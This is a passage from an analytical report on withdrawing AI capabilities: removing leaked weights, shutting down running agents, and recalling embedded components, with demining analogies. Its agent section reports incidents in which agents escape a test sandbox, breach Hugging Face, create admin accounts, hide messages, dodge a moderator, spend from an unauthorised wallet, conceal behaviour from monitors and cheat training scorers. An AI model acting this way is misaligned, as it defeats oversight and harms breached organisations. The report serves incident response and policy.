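In peacetime, nobody adds mines to a minefield, so any clearance reduces the number left. People can keep copying a popular model, so a developer that removed 90 per cent of the copies every month could still see the total grow if the remaining copies multiplied more than tenfold between removals.

The removal rate depends on how many copies the developer finds as well as on whether hosts cooperate. If a developer finds only half the copies and hosts delete 90 per cent of those, r is 0.45, and the stock grows whenever g is above about 1.8. Giving models bland names therefore helps them stay online even when a host acts on every valid complaint.

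Removing copies more often can offset their rapid spread. If the number of copies multiplies by 20 in four weeks, it multiplies by only about 2.1 in one. If hosts remove 90 per cent of the copies every week, the number falls by almost four fifths each week, whereas removing 90 per cent once every four weeks would let it double over that period. With weekly removal, the developer has to search four times as often at first but soon has far fewer copies to deal with.

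Private copies are outside this calculation, and they are like mines in a warehouse, which an army can lay after the field is clear. If private holders upload a further 100 copies each month, the formula becomes:

copies next month = copies now × (1 − r) × g + 100

With r at 0.9 and g at 5, the stock still falls, but it settles at 200 rather than zero. This seems closer to what happened after the Civitai purge, when organised volunteers uploaded models they had saved. Their uploads would have depended much more on the number of volunteers and how long they stayed interested than on how many public copies remained.

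Closing uploaders' accounts may work better than deleting one file at a time. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 archived files on Hugging Face to 942 repositories, which belonged to only 424 accounts. Two of the repositories held the same 9,982 filenames, so removing one would have left a full copy online. Banned users can open new accounts, but they would have to upload everything again, and a host that kept hashes of the removed files could automatically block exact copies.

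Nobody has published a reliable estimate of g for any withdrawn model. A developer could make a rough one by counting public copies each week and recording which are new. If the count keeps rising despite prompt removals, the developer needs to find copies faster or deal with the people uploading them, because sending more notices at the same pace would waste money.

### Is release really irreversible?

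Many writers say that releasing model weights is irreversible. The Centre for Future Generations says open-weight models "cannot be contained" once released, and Tse and colleagues call release one-directional. The evidence supports this view in the sense that no developer can be sure of getting every copy back. WizardLM-2 was public for only a few hours, which was long enough for people to download copies.

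Withdrawing a model can still limit its use, because most people don't run large models on their own computers. They use a website or pay a company to run the model, and those services can be shut off. Wang and colleagues found two companies offering access to 3,930 of the harmful image models. AI Forensics tested nine of the most popular image-editing tools that users run on Hugging Face's cloud service, and seven would undress a woman in a picture, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. Hugging Face could shut these tools down as easily as Anthropic suspended Fable 5. Users with a copy of the weights could continue only if they had suitable hardware and knew how to use it.

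Hosts have more influence over the largest models. Tse and colleagues note that running and adapting a frontier open-weight model takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the people who can misuse one independently are mostly well resourced. A small image model that runs on a home computer is much harder to restrict through hosts.

Developers can also stop updating and supporting a model. Businesses may then stop using it, because they need somebody to fix faults. But this could leave people who keep using it worse off, since they would no longer receive safety fixes.

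How much these measures reduce misuse depends on who the misusers are. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing them by technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Losing a convenient website is a serious obstacle for someone with little skill and no suitable computer, but it would barely hinder a criminal group with engineers and several months to spare.

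Casual misusers can also get help from determined ones. On the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied, people who lacked the skill to make deepfakes posted photographs and asked others to make them. A small group of active producers answered many of these requests. Removing an easy tool would do little to protect victims if its former users turned to such a group. More than half of the deepfakes on the board showed people who weren't celebrities, and newer tools can work from a single photograph, so deleting models of named celebrities does not protect most victims there.

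There is some evidence that closing one service moves misuse elsewhere. The deepfake site MrDeepfakes shut down in May 2025 after losing an essential service provider, a week after the US House of Representatives passed a law against sharing such images. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) covers three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. It uses the volume of other pornography on each site to estimate how many deepfake posts there would have been without the closure and the new law. Actual activity stayed at or above the estimate on all three sites.

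Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events redistributed deepfake activity rather than suppressing it. Their data is strong evidence that activity did not fall on these three sites, but weaker evidence about the total, because they could not see every other site. Activity on one of the three had also begun to rise before the law passed, and AI tools were improving throughout, which could have increased deepfakes faster than other pornography even if MrDeepfakes had stayed open. The study concerns an image-sharing site, not a model, so withdrawing a model could have a different effect.

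Withdrawing the convenient versions of a model can reduce the number of misusers much more than it reduces harm. Suppose 1,000 casual misusers each cause one unit of harm and ten determined ones each cause 100, for a total of 2,000 units. If withdrawal stops 800 of the casual misusers and none of the determined ones, the number of misusers falls by 79 per cent, but harm falls by only 40 per cent. If half of those 800 then persuade a skilled user to do the work for them, harm falls by only 20 per cent.

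A 20 per cent reduction could still justify a few hundred notices if the harm consists of many separate abuses, as it does with sexual deepfakes. It would help little if the worry were that one capable group might use the model to build a biological weapon. Developers should plan for that kind of hazard as if release were irreversible, even though they can still make the model much less convenient for everyone else.

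## Stopping agents that are already at work

Unlike a downloaded model that nobody is running, an agent at work keeps acting until somebody stops it. It can change records, send messages, spend money and start other programs, so there may be more to clean up every day. Ending the program is usually quick, but finding out what it did and putting that right can take far longer.

### Who can stop the agent

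A model developer that also runs the agent controls the model, the machines and usually the accounts, so it can stop everything without asking anyone, but it first has to notice that something is wrong.

When a customer runs an agent on a hosted model, the developer can cut off the model, but the customer holds the passwords and decides which tasks run on a schedule. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that checks customers' agents and can stop a conversation when it flags a possible problem. The agent doesn't wait for the check, so it may already have acted. A flag means only that somebody should review the agent's actions, and the customer must then work out whether it did anything wrong. If the customer has set the agent to switch to another company's model when the first is unavailable, cutting off the first won't stop the agent.

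The developer can't stop an agent that runs on downloaded open weights on a machine the user controls. The user can turn it off. If the user refuses or nobody can find them, the services the agent uses can block its accounts, and if the machine is rented, the rental company can disconnect it. Each service can protect only itself, so the agent may carry on elsewhere.

### The shutdown procedure

| Step | Main cost | Records needed beforehand |
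|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the agent and its owner | Staff time, especially if several agents share an account | A list linking each agent to its accounts and a responsible person |
| 2. Cut off its access to a model | Useful work on the same access stops too | The model, access key and machine it uses |
| 3. Revoke its passwords and keys | Other programs that share them stop working | Every key issued to it, and what else uses that key |
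| 4. Cancel scheduled tasks | A search of each system that can start a task | Timers, queued jobs and automatic triggers |
| 5. Check for other agents it started | A search for programs and accounts created while it was active | Logs showing who or what created each one |
| 6. Notify the services it touched | Writing notices and answering questions | Logs of outside connections, and a security contact for each service |
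| 7. Reverse its actions where possible | People's judgement, repairs and compensation | Copies of the data from before each change |

Cleaning up before the agent has stopped can be a waste of time. In 2026, OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by the agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). When a moderator started deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Only OpenAI, not the moderator, could cut off the agents' model.

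If an agent is doing harm, responders should cut it off as soon as they know which account or machine to block, and look for its owner afterwards. They should also save a record of what the agent was doing, because a sudden stop can leave a task half finished. For example, a payment may have been taken for an order that the agent never placed.

Revoking a key takes minutes if only the agent uses it. If ten programs share the key, all ten stop until somebody gives them new keys. Scheduled tasks are easy to forget because nothing seems to be running. A task that starts every Monday could restart the agent, and if the system issues new keys automatically, the agent would regain access.

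Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) reports that some agents have interfered with monitoring by trying to conceal their behaviour. Responders should therefore rely on logs that the agent could not edit.

### An invented example: 4,000 changes

An agent has keys to 12 services and has made 4,000 changes to a company's records before anyone stops it. Software can compare most of these with the agent's instructions and confirm that they are harmless, but 5 per cent need a person's review, at 15 minutes each:

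4,000 × 0.05 × 15 minutes = 3,000 minutes = 50 hours

The review costs $4,000 at $80 an hour, before anyone repairs any damage. Revoking and replacing the keys adds only six hours if it takes half an hour per service.

The 5 per cent figure depends on good logs. If the company can't tell what each record contained before the agent changed it, a person may have to review all 4,000 changes, which would take 1,000 hours. Automatic sorting also makes mistakes. If it wrongly passes 1 per cent of the other 3,800 changes, 38 bad ones will stay in the records after the review.

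The time before anyone notices matters just as much. If the agent makes 400 changes a day, it reaches 4,000 in ten days, and each further day adds five hours of review. In the Medicare case described below, 83 days passed between an agent's breach of a government website and the developer's first message to the agency. At 400 changes a day, an agent would make 33,200 changes in that time, and reviewing them would take 415 hours.

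### OpenAI's shutdown in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, but the shutdown followed much the same steps as withdrawing a released product. OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of it.

A monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19, and staff began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours later, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The next day they ended six programs that the agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and disabled 311 file stores that the agents had used to exchange messages. They also began rebuilding the affected group of servers and its database and storage. By July 23 OpenAI had shut down all the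 work it knew of that used this family of models. On July 29 it found and shut down one more, little-used version.

OpenAI needed ten days from the alert to find the last version, although it owned the model and controlled the systems running it. A customer whose agents are spread across several suppliers would probably find this harder.

An earlier clean-up had failed. On July 5, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and later rebuilt the service. Testing resumed on July 7. By July 8 the agents had regained internet access and set up a new way to exchange messages, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The responders had closed the route they knew about, but did not yet understand how widely the agents were communicating.

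Agents can also use what earlier agents leave behind. On July 19, agents running on a different model found key material from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. The fifth step of the procedure should therefore include a search for stored keys and files as well as for running programs.

OpenAI accepts that some early signs could have prompted it to respond sooner. In May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity on June 27, but they decided that the test did not need to stop. The agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later. Stopping that test might not have prevented the break-in, because the agents later escaped through a different flaw.

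### The cost of finding out months later

OpenAI then began searching its old records for similar behaviour. On September 17, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first six reports under the company's new disclosure framework. By mid-October its disclosure page listed 19 incidents, the earliest from January and the latest from October 6. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), most date from May or June, and OpenAI took months to find or disclose them. In one, an agent being tested on June 26 found a cryptocurrency wallet it had not been given and made a payment from it. OpenAI learned of this in September.

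The search covers about 50 petabytes of records and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to TechSpot. OpenAI uses roughly 7,000 Nvidia processors to pick out possible cases, which human investigators then examine. The daily cost is about $3 per processor per hour, so it may cover only the computing and not the investigators' pay.

By September 26 OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. A month of searching at $500,000 a day would cost $15 million, or $150,000 for each of 100 organisations. This figure, like the cost per mine in a thinly mined field, depends mostly on how much searching is done. It doesn't measure the damage, because OpenAI also sends notices when it can't tell whether the information an agent reached was meant to be public.

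OpenAI's daily figure doesn't include the work that organisations do after they receive notices. If each of 100 organisations spends 40 hours checking its systems, that adds 4,000 hours.

The best-documented delay is in Australia. An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. The dates come from government emails and other documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

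| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---:|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11 | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the flaw in its portal | 88 |

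OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and then at least another 29 to report it. It emailed the report to an address for security tips from the public, where staff found it in a daily check almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or kept access to the portal. But the agency didn't know about the flaw for 12 weeks, during which somebody else could have used it.

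OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that it should have handled its response better. It reported its next Australian case much faster. On September 29 it discovered that its agents had reached non-public bushfire data on a New South Wales government website in June, and it told the state after a 48-hour review, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. But nobody had noticed the access for at least 91 days, and faster reporting could not make up for that delay.

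These 19 incidents are a poor basis for estimating how often agents misbehave, because they come from one company that searched its own records and chose to publish the results. Other developers may have had fewer incidents or searched less thoroughly. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that existing US transparency laws would not cover such events.

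### Identifiers, registers and abandoned agents

Hugging Face announced its break-in on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, when it contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials and the two companies found the same credentials and outside account in their investigations. An agent identifier, a code sent with each request to show which agent made it, could shorten this kind of search. A register would link the code to an owner and an emergency contact, much as a vehicle register links a number plate to a keeper.

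The code should refer to a particular agent, because a service that has only the company's name might have to block all of that company's agents to stop one. The service also needs a way to check that the code is genuine, such as a digital signature. The register could keep owners' names private and pass on urgent messages, because a public list of everyone who runs an agent at home would be a serious intrusion. It should also hold security contacts for the services. If OpenAI had had a direct contact at Services Australia, its warning might not have sat in a public inbox.

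An identifier would work best for ordinary faults, such as an agent that floods a booking site with requests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's credentials and sent some of their traffic through another company's systems, which could have hidden or removed an identifier. Criminals would have no reason to register.

A company can start with a register of its own agents, which it can create without anyone else's agreement. The register should list each agent's owner, model, keys, scheduled tasks and permitted services. These entries supply most of the records for the first four steps of a shutdown, and keeping them up to date probably takes a few minutes per agent each month.

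Companies can also try to prevent abandoned agents, which keep running after their owner has left or forgotten them. An agent on a hosted model will normally stop when nobody pays the bill, but one with open weights can run for as long as its machine has power. A company can set every key to expire after, say, 90 days unless a named person renews it. This works like a mine that disarms itself, but a useful agent will also stop if its owner misses the renewal date.

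No published count seems to separate abandoned agents from those still in use. Internet scans can find agent software whose controls are open to strangers, but they count responding addresses, and one address may run several agents or none. They also miss agents behind a firewall and can't show whether an owner still checks on the agent. A scan is therefore more like an early list of suspected minefields than a count of mines. Scans are most useful for finding owners to warn, since a stranger who can reach an agent's controls may be able to use its keys.

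### What stopping an agent leaves behind

Turning off an agent prevents further actions but doesn't undo what it has already done. Some actions are easy to reverse. The DSEwiki moderator could delete posts, and the site's edit history let researchers reconstruct the deleted pages. A payment is harder to reverse because the recipient may have to agree to return it.

Copied information is the hardest to deal with. The agents that broke into Hugging Face downloaded four private collections of its code. OpenAI can delete its copies, and Hugging Face can change any passwords in the code, but neither can make the code secret again if somebody else obtained it. The same is true of the non-public data from the Medicare portal, although that seems to have done little harm.

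Other people may also have acted on a change before anyone reverses it. If an agent wrongly halves a shop's prices, restoring them takes seconds, but the shop must still decide whether to honour the orders customers placed in the meantime. The longer the mistake lasts, the more orders there are. Restoring yesterday's backup could make things worse by erasing genuine orders along with the agent's changes.

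When an agent is still in training, its actions can also affect the model. Forlini reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has argued that OpenAI's scoring programs probably rewarded cheating they failed to detect, which would make later versions more likely to cheat. OpenAI found that one training run had reinforced this kind of behaviour. On July 25 it stopped training and running the main model and its derivatives, and it moved the saved versions into restricted storage. If it had only ended the agents' programs, the same tendencies would have remained in the weights and carried over to the next agent built on them.

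## Removing AI components built into other products

A hospital's dictation system may contain a speech model that its doctors and managers have never heard of. Withdrawing that model means finding every product that contains it, persuading each maker to act, and checking that the products still work. Apart from some medical device recalls, there is little evidence on how such withdrawals turn out for AI. Carmakers and software companies have done similar work for much longer.

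### Several suppliers deep

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a speech-recognition model. A second company trains it further on medical vocabulary, a third puts the result into dictation software, and a fourth builds that software into a records system for hospitals. Each company knows its own supplier and customers, but perhaps nobody else in the chain. The developer's only record may be an anonymous download. If the second company used a hosted version instead, the developer would see that company's account but not the hospitals using the final product.

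A warning from the developer has to pass through four links to reach a hospital. If each link passes on 80 per cent of the warnings it receives, about 41 per cent reach the hospital.

A company may not have chosen the component. Sonatype, which sells tools for managing software components, explains in *Unnecessary Risk* (2025) that software packages often bring in other packages automatically. When someone finds a fault, it can be unclear which team should fix it or which products contain it. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria gives the example of PHP, a programming language best known for running websites. It is also inside 12-year-old home routers, storage devices and office appliances, whose owners see only a settings page.

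AI products may be especially prone to failing together. Tse and colleagues point out that when many products rely on the same few open models, one flaw can cause failures in all of them.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's parts. Manufacturers have long kept such lists for physical goods, and a US government agency formalised the idea for software in 2018, according to *TAIBOM* (2025). The list gives each part's origin, dependencies and known vulnerabilities. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) names three main formats, SPDX, CycloneDX and SWID tags, and finds that none captures the full complexity of an AI system.

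An AI bill of materials is meant to fill that gap. To be useful in a withdrawal, it should identify the exact weights, the model they came from and any further training. It should also list the hosted services the product calls, because a supplier can change a hosted model without changing anything inside the product. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) argues that companies should use these lists to check systems and assess risks, instead of filing them as proof of compliance.

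Few companies keep either kind of list. *AIBoMGen* (2026) attributes this to limited awareness, immature tools and the manual work of keeping the lists up to date. SPDX and CycloneDX now have fields for AI, but the main commercial platforms for training models don't record a model's origins automatically.

From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most connected products to draw up a software bill, but the bill need only cover the top-level components. The bill for the hospital records system could therefore list the dictation software and omit the speech model inside it. Even a complete bill shows only what is in a product, so the maker also needs records of who bought it.

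### Remote updates and visits to the garage

American regulators call almost any remedy for a safety defect a "recall", including a software update installed in the car owner's driveway. Most of these recalls are really remediation, because the car stays in use with the fault corrected.

In a traditional recall the repair is free, but the owner has to take the car to a dealer, and many don't. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, 60 per cent of the vehicles that major manufacturers recalled between 2014 and 2018 had been repaired by the fifth quarter of the recall. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade body, puts the average completion rate at 83 per cent for newer vehicles and 44 per cent for those between five and ten years old. An AI component in a long-lived product would probably also become harder to reach over time, as owners move house or sell the product.

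Remote updates avoid the visit. AutoSoftToday's *Software Recall Statistics* (2026), an unofficial compilation, counts 24 US software recalls between January 1 and March 10, 2026. Manufacturers chose remote updates for half of them, and that half covered 85 per cent of the 6.4 million affected vehicles. The average remote recall involved about 455,000 vehicles, against 80,000 for the others. These figures cover planned repairs, not completed ones. The enthusiast site Drive Tesla Canada describes compliance with remote updates as almost perfect, which is plausible but needs a better source.

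A software update can be quick to deliver but still be a poor remedy. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States because the controls on Autosteer, which keeps a car in its lane, might not stop drivers from misusing it. Tesla sent the cars an update with more alerts. Four months later NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update was adequate, because cars that had received it were still crashing. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part.

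Completion rates include these repairs even when they don't work. In May 2025 Volvo recalled 413,151 vehicles to correct the software for their rear-view cameras. Dealers had applied the fix to 92.56 per cent of them when Volvo replaced the recall with a new one in December, according to AutoSoftToday's *2025 Automotive Software Recalls*. The completion rate went back to zero, and about 382,000 vehicles needed a second visit. Another fault, a fire risk in nearly 700,000 vehicles, took five recalls over three years. The early remedies changed only the software, and the last one also replaced fuel injectors.

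GAO, the US government's audit office, reports that NHTSA is seeing more recalls that remote updates can fix. But NHTSA (2025) classes recalls fixed remotely as high-risk for monitoring, alongside those involving air bags or more than 150,000 cars. NHTSA also warns against comparing completion rates between recalls, because parts shortages can delay some repairs, so the gap between 60 per cent and "almost perfect" is only a rough guide to the advantage of updating remotely.

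### Recalls of AI medical devices

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration with the agency's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3 per cent). They counted a recall once for each device it covered, so a single fault could produce several events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the events and about 935,000 units.

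About 43 per cent of the events happened within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. That route doesn't require new trials on patients. When the study ended, 108 events were unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. Some manufacturers may have repaired their devices before the FDA closed the file, so the number of unresolved events doesn't show how many faulty devices were still in use.

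A later study suggests that recalls are much more common when the software comes with hardware. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days. The recall rate was 12.1 per cent for devices that combined software and hardware and 2.1 per cent for standalone software.

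Some of that difference may come from mechanical or electrical faults unrelated to AI. Manufacturers can also correct standalone software with an update that they don't label as a recall, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their count omits these updates. The true number of corrections to medical AI is therefore probably higher than either study found.

### How long Log4j outlived its fix

Log4j is a free component that many Java programs use to keep logs. In November 2021 its maintainers learned that an attacker could take over a computer by getting Log4j to record a specially written line of text. They released a fix about two weeks later, and governments and companies around the world rushed to find out where they were using Log4j.

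Sonatype runs the main public store of Java components and has tracked downloads of Log4j since its security flaw was disclosed. In 2022, 40 per cent of downloads were of vulnerable versions, according to SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later*. The share had fallen to 13 per cent by late 2024 and was about the same in 2025, at roughly 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads. Progress seems to have stalled even though the fix is free and the flaw is one of the most famous in computing.

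Downloads are an imperfect measure because a company's automated systems may fetch the same version hundreds of times, and a server that nobody has updated since 2021 won't appear at all. But a different method gives a similar result. ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?* cites Contrast Security's finding in late 2024 that 12 per cent of running Java applications used vulnerable versions.

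In 2025 the vulnerable share varied by country, from 8 per cent in Brazil and France and 9 per cent in the United States to 28 per cent in China and 29 per cent in India. Since the same fix was available everywhere, local habits probably explain much of the difference. Sonatype describes teams that lock a component to one version, copy the settings into each new project and never look at them again. Their managers reward them for adding new features rather than for replacing a logging tool.

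### When the fix breaks something else

Log4j was a favourable case because most users could simply install a newer version. Sonatype's data on three other Java components shows far less progress.

| Component | What the fix involves | Vulnerable share of downloads, 2025 |
|---|---|---:|
| Log4j | A new version, with worldwide publicity | 13% |
| jdom2 | A minor update, available since 2021 | 58% |
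| snappy | Changing a compression tool inside large data systems | 99.6% |
| commons-lang | Rewriting code to suit an incompatible version | 99.9% |

The last figure covers only the months since the fix appeared in July 2025. It may also overstate the problem, because developers who moved to the new version download it under another name. Even so, the table suggests that people put off a repair when it might disturb something that works. Replacing an AI model usually carries that risk, because two models can accept the same requests and still give different answers. The product's maker therefore has to retest every function that uses those answers.

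Suppose a maker has sold 100,000 devices that contain a faulty model. In the table below, the 60 per cent completion rate for visits comes from the American vehicle data, and every other number is invented.

| Remedy | Calculation | Cost | Devices not reached |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Small correction, sent remotely | $0.5m + 95,000 × $1 | $0.6m | 5,000 |
| Small correction, made by a technician | $0.5m + 60,000 × $150 | $9.5m | 40,000 |
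| New model, sent remotely | $0.6m + 5 functions × $0.2m + $0.5m for recertification | $2.1m | 5,000 |

Technicians' visits are the most expensive remedy when there are many devices. If the maker had sold only 1,000, the total with visits would be about $0.6 million, but a new model would still cost $2 million, because retesting and recertification cost the same for any number of devices. Replacement is therefore likely to be hardest to afford for specialised equipment with few customers.

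Recertification also takes time. If a regulator has to approve the changed product, customers must either keep using the faulty version or go without while they wait.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Waiting is more dangerous when attackers can learn about a fault as quickly as the people repairing it. On October 21, 2026, the PHP project released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that researchers had found with the help of AI. The flaws could let an attacker run programs on a web server without logging in. News of them leaked before the fixes were ready, and many people feared that attackers with AI tools would move faster than administrators could. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects reports that some websites went offline as a precaution.

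*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the earliest known attack attempt was on October 17, four days before the fixes. *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (GreyNoise, 2026) reports 209,276 attempts against the security company's decoy servers by October 28. Only two had succeeded, both from the same address.

Decoys can miss a carefully targeted attack. Corvin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers struck targets in four countries and compromised 24 firewalls. But SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no sign of the feared wave of attacks, and by December Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security profession had overreacted.

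Sanabria attributes the small number of known breaches to flaws that were very hard to exploit and public attack programs that didn't work, which gave administrators time to install the fixes. The small number therefore doesn't show that the emergency was a false alarm, only that an early leak need not lead to mass attacks if the leaked information is hard to turn into a working attack.

Many servers had no official fix to install. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that the PHP project fixed versions 8.2 and later but not 8.1 or earlier. According to *2,6 millones de hosts todavía corren PHP 7.4 sin soporte* (Blanco, 2026), 2,650,830 servers still reported running version 7.4 a week after the release, more than three times as many as reported running 8.2. Some may have fixes from a hosting company that don't show in the version number. The owners of the rest would have to upgrade,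 which could break an old website. Owners of products built on an AI model that its developer no longer supports would face the same choice.

### Leaving a flawed component in place

Before the fixes arrived, some administrators blocked file uploads to make PHP2Shell harder to exploit, while the rest of their sites kept working. A PHP developer warned that only the fix would remove the danger, but a limit like this can be reasonable for a few hours, or for longer if removing the component would do more harm than the fault.

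Imagine a hospital uses an AI tool to spot strokes on brain scans. Each year the tool helps 50 patients whom doctors would otherwise have treated too late. It also harms 30 by giving false reassurance, almost always on scans from one type of scanner. The hospital has four options, and the numbers given for them are also invented.

| Option | Patients helped | Patients harmed | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
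| No change | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Warning to staff | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Block on scans from the faulty type | 45 | 3 | 42 |
| Removal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The block is the best option because the fault is concentrated in a small part of the tool's work. If the fault could occur on any scan and harmed 60 patients a year, the hospital could not block it this way. A warning that halved the harm would leave the tool helping 20 more patients a year than it harmed. But if staff ignored the warning, the tool would do more harm than good, and the hospital should remove it.

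Keeping a flawed component with a limit or warning is justified if that is better for the people affected than removing it until a replacement is ready. If a safe replacement is available immediately, there is little reason to keep the flawed version. A tool that does more good than harm overall can still be unfair, because the patients it harms are not the ones it helps. If the harm fell mostly on one group of patients, the overall benefit would be a weak reason to keep the tool.

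Hospitals may struggle to estimate how much removing an AI tool would harm patients. The review *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that the FDA's clearance process mostly requires a new device to be substantially equivalent to an existing one, not to improve patients' health. Without evidence that a tool helps patients, a hospital can't assume that removing it would hurt them.

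Warnings deserve particular suspicion. In Ren and colleagues' study, the problem reported for the largest number of recalled devices was that people had not used them as the manufacturer expected. More instructions may do little for users who already ignore the existing ones, and Tesla's extra alerts did not settle the regulator's concerns about Autosteer. A limit built into the software is usually safer than a warning. It should also have an expiry date and a named person responsible for the permanent repair. Otherwise the temporary limit may stay in place too long, as old versions of jdom2 did.

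### Duties to correct and recall under EU law

Article 20 of the EU's AI Act covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as systems that select job applicants or act as safety components in certain products. A provider with reason to think that its system violates the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and notify the authorities.

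Article 26 requires deployers to suspend use of a high-risk system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create such a danger. They must also tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. In the hospital example, administrators couldn't wait for the maker to act before suspending the system.

When a high-risk AI system is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device, and the manufacturer sells both under its own name, Article 25 treats the manufacturer as the system's provider. The manufacturer is then responsible for correcting the system, although it may know less about the model than any other company in the supply chain. Article 25 therefore requires providers and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The exemption for free and open-source tools does not cover general-purpose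 models. It is hard to see how the developer of an open-weight model could sign such an agreement with a manufacturer it does not know about.

The EU postponed these duties in 2026. They will apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Commission's separate powers over providers of general-purpose models already apply.

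The General Product Safety Regulation has applied to consumer products since December 2024. A manufacturer that learns its product is dangerous must act immediately and must directly contact every affected customer it can identify. Its recall notice must not play down the danger with words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary". The manufacturer must normally offer customers a choice of at least two remedies from repair, replacement and refund. Cars and medical devices have their own safety laws.

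New EU liability rules cover products sold after December 9, 2026, and treat software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for harm that a safety update would have prevented, if supplying the update was within its control. It can also be liable when a supplier's component is defective, so it has a strong reason to ask suppliers for a bill of materials before buying their components.

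## Deciding when a withdrawal is finished, and managing what remains

Deminers can't prove that a field contains no mines. They search it by an agreed method, record what they did, and hand it over when more searching wouldn't be worth the effort. A company withdrawing an AI capability also has to stop searching at some point, usually without knowing whether copies remain. No AI regulator or standards body seems to have set out how to choose that point, so the demining standard for land release is a useful starting point.

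### The evidence needed to release land

The international standard is IMAS 07.11, *Land Release* (2009), which the UN Mine Action Service (UNMAS) had amended five times by February 2019. According to Landmine Monitor (2010), it was a response to surveys that had greatly overestimated suspected areas or listed the wrong ones, though some people dismissed it as existing good practice under a new name. Under the standard, a programme must show with "justifiable confidence" that an area contains no explosives, or that deminers have removed all those it contained.

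Each country sets its own criteria, but *All Reasonable Effort (ARE)* (2021), an advisory note on applying the standard, gives examples of evidence that a country might accept. A programme could cancel a suspected area without entering it if the landowner and two other people confirmed that somebody had farmed it to a depth of 10 centimetres for three years. It could also do so if builders had worked there to a depth of a metre for three months without an accident. After a technical survey, it could release an entire area if deminers had searched at least a quarter of it by hand and found no direct evidence of explosives.

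A country also sets the minimum depth to which deminers must clear land and the size of the smallest object they must find. Land cleared to 20 centimetres may be safe to plough but not to dig foundations in, so the next user needs to know the depth.

Under the standard, fear alone is also not enough evidence to list an area. A programme can't release an area just because its mines cause little trouble, though it can postpone clearing it. By the same rules, a company would not list a customer as holding a model just because of a rumour, or mark a copy as withdrawn just because hardly anybody used it.

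### Confidence, not certainty

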